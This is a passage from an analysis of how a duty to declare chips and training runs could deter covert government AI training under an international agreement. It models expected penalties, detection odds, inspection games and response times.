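| *L* | Loss that a serious response imposes | 100 |

Without a declaration duty, only proof of forbidden training counts against the government, so its expected cost is:

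*s* × *v*₀ × *c*₀ × *L* = 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 6.4

With the duty, that proof still counts. Another 70 per cent of traces (*v*₁ − *v*₀) prove only that the government left something out of its declaration, which used to be no breach at all. The expected cost becomes:

*s* × [*v*₀ × *c*₀ + (*v*₁ − *v*₀) × *c*₁] × *L* = 0.4 × [0.16 + 0.42] × 100 = 23.2

A government that considers only the average outcome will go ahead with a secret training run if it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. The duty therefore deters a government that expects to gain between 6.4 and 23.2 from the run, but not one that expects to gain 50.

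| Case | Cost without the duty | Cost with the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Values above | 6.4 | 23.2 |
| Other states rarely respond to a reporting breach (*c*₁ = 0.05) | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Traces rarely surface (*s* = 0.05) | 0.8 | 2.9 |

In the last case the duty still multiplies the expected penalty by about 3.6, as in the first, but the result is too small to deter many governments. Harsher treatment of reporting breaches would not help much, because the duty makes each piece of evidence more valuable but does little where there is no evidence. Even if every proven omission brought a serious response, the expected penalty at *s* = 0.05 would be only 4.3.

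The calculation assumes that once others decide to respond, they penalize a reporting breach as heavily as forbidden training. They would probably penalize it less. If the penalty for a reporting breach were half as large, the calculated penalty in the first case would be 14.8 instead of 23.2.

States could also adopt the duty without a ban. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. Neither would have to stop training, and each would get some warning of what the other was building. The expected loss from an undeclared run would then be 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 21.6, nearly as much as with a ban. Governments would also be less tempted to hide a run, because they could train the same model openly and would gain only secrecy by hiding it.

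### Whether the duty would bring more evidence to light

So far we have assumed that *s* is the same with and without the duty, but the duty might raise it. A government that hides a cluster has to keep it out of the chip register and make the register agree with sales records, transfer notices and electricity accounts. A single mismatch among these records gives inspectors something to investigate.

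Forgers can do some of this. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Allen cited a press investigation of people who smuggled servers containing Nvidia chips to China. When the smugglers heard that an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of the missing servers and attached them to other servers, so an inspector who read only the labels would have found nothing wrong.

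A register also narrows the search. Suppose satellite images show 100 large data centres in a country and the register lists 95 of them. Inspectors can start with the other five, whereas without the register they would have to find out what all 100 were doing. This works only for buildings that analysts can recognise as data centres in satellite images, which rules out most of the smaller ones.

The duty probably helps whistleblowers most. An electrician may not know what a cluster is computing or whether the run is above the limit, but he can report an address and a rough number of chips, which the inspectorate can check against the register. Without the duty, he would have to know something about the training to report anything useful.

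In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the US research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count whistleblower programmes among six largely independent ways of checking compliance. They consider such programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

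The more people know about a secret cluster, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent with 50 people, 63 per cent with 1,000, and close to 100 per cent with 10,000. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government can choose loyal people and frighten all of them at once, so these figures are probably too high for a well-run project.

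Governments could also try to make each insider more likely to talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests setting up anonymous reporting channels and having world leaders state publicly that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence, even if a superior ordered it. It also suggests sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a covert project and catch the researchers or chip owners who agree to join. Stings might make people wary of genuine recruiters too.

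Scher and colleagues add that people working on a secret project may themselves fear superintelligence. Some would, but an engineer who believes his country needs the model for its defence has a reason to keep quiet.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. But they think secret data centres may be difficult to find, and would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on finding them. According to a United Nations brief (2025), reports by AI developers do not replace outside verification. If nobody checks the declarations, filing a false one is no riskier than filing a true one.

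The value of *v*₁ also depends on whether inspectors can get in, so it is higher if the agreement makes obstruction itself a breach. Baker and colleagues mention the further option of presuming that a state that refuses to co-operate is hiding a substantive violation. This is riskier, since the governments that invaded Iraq in 2003 also took poor co-operation as a sign of hidden weapons.

### How likely a covert project is to be found

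Nobody has measured the chance of detecting a covert AI project, and the nuclear record is only a partial guide. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the strongest verification systems for non-proliferation, US-Russian missile treaties and nuclear tests have had no known major failures and detected the few known serious attempts at cheating. Undetected attempts would be missing from this record. The paper also reports that weaker predecessors of these systems missed major violations. An AI inspectorate would start without decades of corrections, so those predecessors may be the better comparison.

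*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the risk that a hidden nuclear programme escapes discovery by multiplying the rate of attempts by the chance of missing one and adding up the results over the planning period. The paper sets its detection rate to match the IAEA's target of about 90 per cent for significant diversions of material, and infers that inspectors would miss about 10 per cent of undeclared enrichment. That 10 per cent seems too low, because inspectors can aim for 90 per cent detection when they have accounts of the material and access to the plant, and an undeclared plant provides neither. Likewise, *s* could be high for chips that vanish from a monitored building but low for chips that were never in one.

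Chip smuggling provides some evidence about AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through 2025 in violation of US export controls, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000. So about 45 per cent of the smuggled capacity has left some public trace if the median is right, but only about 18 per cent if the highest figure is right.

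These percentages are an imperfect guide to *s*. Much of the evidence appeared after the chips had gone, and inspectors could know that chips had reached China without knowing which building they were in. On the other hand, the smugglers didn't face a worldwide register or inspectors at the factories. A treaty would make smuggling harder, at least for new chips.

In a post on covert projects by states that have joined its proposed agreement, MIRI argues for optimism. It expects inspectors to locate the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones, and to keep finding hidden chips while others wear out. A covert project would also need people who know how to advance AI. Inspectors could keep track of 500 people, and the post's author guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate.

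A secret project would therefore have to escape several kinds of monitoring at once. If inspectors had four independent methods, each with a 30 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that all four would fail is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, so *s* could be as high as 76 per cent. The methods are unlikely to be fully independent, because a government that is good at hiding chips is probably also good at hiding researchers. MIRI's paper also acknowledges that verification would be harder if AI systems took over much of the research.

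The same post's guess is that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would slip through. Even 10,000 would be enough to exceed the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days, if one government had all the chips and could run them together. MIRI thinks the number would probably be too small to be a major concern, but admits this is hard to predict.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for hidden capacity the most likely point of failure, and think it would fail first as smaller clusters became dangerous. They think inspectors could still control declared chips and follow new ones from the factory even if the limit on training fell, but without a working search they would be monitoring "only the compute that actors choose to show". Their argument also suggests that the search matters most during the talks. If inspectors can follow every new chip, the hidden ones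 must date from before the agreement, so a government planning to cheat would do much of its hiding then.

MIRI is most confident about finding a network of many small sites, while Koopmanschap and Barten are worried about a single ordinary-looking building, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. If *s* is near 1 for the network and near 0.05 for the building, as it may be, the duty would deter undeclared training across many small sites but hardly affect training in a single building.

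Whether that matters depends on how much a government could achieve in the small building. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI's future, has described a US-Chinese agreement called Plan A. In that scenario, it estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, report that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects.

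This is an estimate of success, so it can't be used as a value for *s*. A project with a 50 per cent chance of staying hidden, and a 15 per cent chance of winning if it stayed hidden, would have a 7.5 per cent chance overall. Most of the deterrence here comes from the low chance of winning rather than from the inspectors. That low chance depends on the open projects continuing. If an agreement halted them, as MIRI wants, a covert project would have nobody to keep up with.

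One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might agree to the plan and cheat even if its secret project had little chance of success, because the agreement would slow America down. That gives China a reason to sign but not to run a secret project, since America would slow down whether or not China cheated. The objection does show that a signature is weak evidence of good faith.

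### Whether other governments would respond

In his 1961 essay *After Detection – What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of discovery does not deter a violator by itself. The violator must also expect the other side to respond, and expect the harm from that response to exceed the gain from the violation. In the calculation above, this is the difference between a *c*₁ of 0.6 and one of 0.05.

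The IAEA's record suggests something in between. Of the four states whose undeclared nuclear work the Board dealt with between 2003 and 2006, only Iran ended up under sanctions. If *c*₁ were one in four, the expected cost of a secret run would be 13.4 with the duty, about twice the cost without it. Four cases are far too few to establish *c*₁, and Iran was sanctioned as much because of its defiance as because of its omissions.

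Studies of AI verification mostly leave this question open. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly end their analysis at detection and don't specify what response would follow or what deterrence would require. The problem they raise about hidden capacity would be serious even if inspectors found everything, because detection without a response carries no expected penalty.

In its post on covert projects, MIRI argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everybody would go to extreme lengths to stop it, up to destroying another country's AI infrastructure. In a companion post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI describes an escalation from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. Leaders with this belief would fear an unregistered cluster whatever its owner said about it, so they would respond to a reporting breach almost as strongly as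 to forbidden training.

That would make *c*₁ high, but only among governments that share the belief. A nuclear-armed state may doubt that its rival would bomb a building because it was missing from a register. If it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a penalty of 100, the duty adds very little. A penalty of 30 would deter it more if it were 90 per cent sure of facing it. The expected penalty would then be 0.4 × [0.16 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 30], or about 14, compared with 7.8 in the first case.

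Daley suggests penalties of this more modest kind, such as extra inspections or suspended access to the other side's market. He would have the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on the consequences. This is worth doing because governments find it hardest to agree on a penalty once they know who will face it.

In an agreement between two powers, the most believable threat is that if one side cheats, the other will stop complying too. The other side needs nobody's permission to do this, and it may want to resume training anyway. But a government that values the agreement will hesitate to end it over one undeclared building, and its rival will know that. Smaller penalties let the government respond without leaving the agreement.

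Inspectors may also relax once the penalties look severe. Game theorists study this in "inspection games", which Rudolf Avenhaus and his co-authors applied to nuclear safeguards. In a simple version, a state gains 20 from a violation that nobody finds and loses 80 from one that inspectors find. An inspection always finds a violation. The inspectorate loses 1 for each inspection and 50 for each violation it misses.

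The state would always cheat if the inspectorate never inspected, but constant inspection would be a waste because the state would then never cheat. When each side chooses based on what it expects the other to do, they settle at an inspection rate of 20 per cent and a violation rate of 2 per cent, where neither can do better by changing its own rate.

Now suppose that a declaration duty raises the state's loss from 80 to 180. Inspectors then need to inspect only 10 per cent of the time to keep the state indifferent between cheating and complying, and the state still cheats 2 per cent of the time. The heavier penalty saves the inspectorate money but does not reduce violations. The inspectorate can deter cheating by publicly committing to a rate just above the one that makes the state indifferent, because the state then does better to comply. An agreement should therefore fix a minimum number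 of inspections along with the duty. The MIRI draft's figure of 20 challenge inspections a year is a maximum, so it does not require any inspections.

### Whether there would be time

The IAEA first raised questions about Iran's undeclared sites in 2019 and found Iran non-compliant in 2025, about six years later. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI computing as the use of thousands of chips for "multiple months". If a training run takes four months, a government could complete eighteen of them in six years.

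Inspectors can still seal or remove uranium that they find late, but once a model is trained, its owner can copy the file before they arrive. Daley writes that a system which detects a run only after this point "provides information, not a warning". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) likewise says detection should come before a violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

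Slow procedures reduce *s*, which counts only the traces that surface in time for other governments to act. Suppose a run lasts 120 days and a trace is equally likely to surface on any of them. If governments need 30 days to respond, they can act on traces from the first 90 days, or three-quarters of the total. If they need 90 days, they can act on only a quarter. With the values in the first table, the expected cost falls from 23.2 to 17.4 with a 30-day response and to 5.8 with a 90-day response. The last figure is lower than the 6.4 expected from an immediate response without any duty.

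A duty to register clusters eases this problem, because the breach begins when the chips are installed and lasts as long as they stay there. Suppose inspectors have a 2 per cent chance each month of finding a particular cluster. They would have about an 8 per cent chance of finding it during a four-month training run, but about a 38 per cent chance over two years. If the owner needs several months to install and test the chips, inspectors may find them before training starts. Under a duty that covered only training runs, the owner would have nothing to report until training was about to start.

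The parties could also act before they have settled what a cluster was for. Much of the delay over Iran came from diplomacy and arguments about its explanations, and the parties to an AI agreement could have the same arguments while the cluster is shut down. If they agreed in advance that any unregistered cluster must shut down until inspectors have examined it, a guilty owner would lose the training run, while an innocent one would be without computing for a few weeks. A provisional shutdown is easier to justify than sanctions on the basis of a reporting breach alone. It still requires access to the building, or a government willing to cut off its own cluster.

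For the training run itself, Daley proposes that chips produce evidence of what they are doing and that the parties have a fast procedure for challenging each other. The chip evidence helps only with registered chips.

Late detection can still deter a government that expects to be punished afterwards. MIRI distinguishes this deterrence by punishment, which penalizes a government even if its project succeeds, from deterrence by denial, which stops the project from succeeding. But a government that expects its new model to give it a decisive military advantage may also expect to be safe from punishment by the time its training is detected, so it will be deterred only if it expects to be stopped before it succeeds. The larger the advantage a government expects, the more the duty's deterrent effect depends on detecting and stopping undeclared training quickly.

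### Honest mistakes and the willingness to join

A declaration duty also exposes states that are not cheating to penalties. Deterrence depends on how much worse off a violator is than a state that complies, so the complying state's expected loss has to be subtracted from the violator's. Suppose a state that trains nothing in secret has a 10 per cent chance of being found with an unregistered cluster because a university misread the rules, and that other governments respond as they would to any reporting breach. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6. The violator's is 23.2, so cheating leaves a state 17.2 worse off.

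If honest states had a 30 per cent chance of such an omission, their expected loss would be 18, and the difference between honest and cheating states would shrink to 5.2, less than the 6.4 without any duty. Punishing every omission severely can therefore weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to be punished for clerical errors has less to lose by cheating.

An honest state has less reason to sign if it could face serious penalties for innocent mistakes. Making declarations easy to correct, and reserving serious penalties for omissions that an honest state would rarely make, reduces the burden on honest states much more than on violators.

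Fear of spying is likely to keep more states out of a treaty than fear of false accusation. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but also a chance to spy. The two governments had other differences too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

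Daley thinks AI could make this problem worse. To check a training run, inspectors may want to know how many chips a site has, how it connects them and how busy they are. A rival could use this information to work out how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks lie. AI tools would help the rival learn more from the same data, which it could also store until it had better tools. A government that fears this will hand over less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, and sceptics in the rival country will then demand more access.

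He would limit the damage by separating the answer inspectors need from everything else they might learn, and by letting the inspected state check what they collected and kept. He admits it is still a conjecture that this can work against a determined state. A declaration duty is one of the less revealing forms of reassurance, because a list of buildings and chip numbers gives away less than a view of the training itself.

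*Verification methods for international AI agreements* points out that the effect can run the other way, since nations may be much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. A government willing to restrain itself if its rival does too will not sign without some assurance that the rival will comply. Both effects are probably real, and which is larger depends on the country. Daley expects a state behind in AI to welcome a warning system. A state that is ahead and believes its lead could become permanent has little to gain from one.

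Cost should be a smaller obstacle for the major powers. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that Plan A's monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Smaller states would probably hesitate more, according to MIRI's post on countries outside the agreement, because monitoring would cost them more relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity to build on. The post proposes that rich members share the costs and give others access to supervised computing clusters, while refusing chips to states that stay out and banning imports of their AI services.

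These inducements would work on a country that buys its chips abroad, but they would have much less influence on the United States and China. If either refused to join, the agreement would not cover a large share of the world's chips. If the two cannot agree on inspections, they could start with what each can already observe, as governments did in 1963. They would declare the largest clusters and runs, where satellites provide a check, and leave the smaller ones for later.
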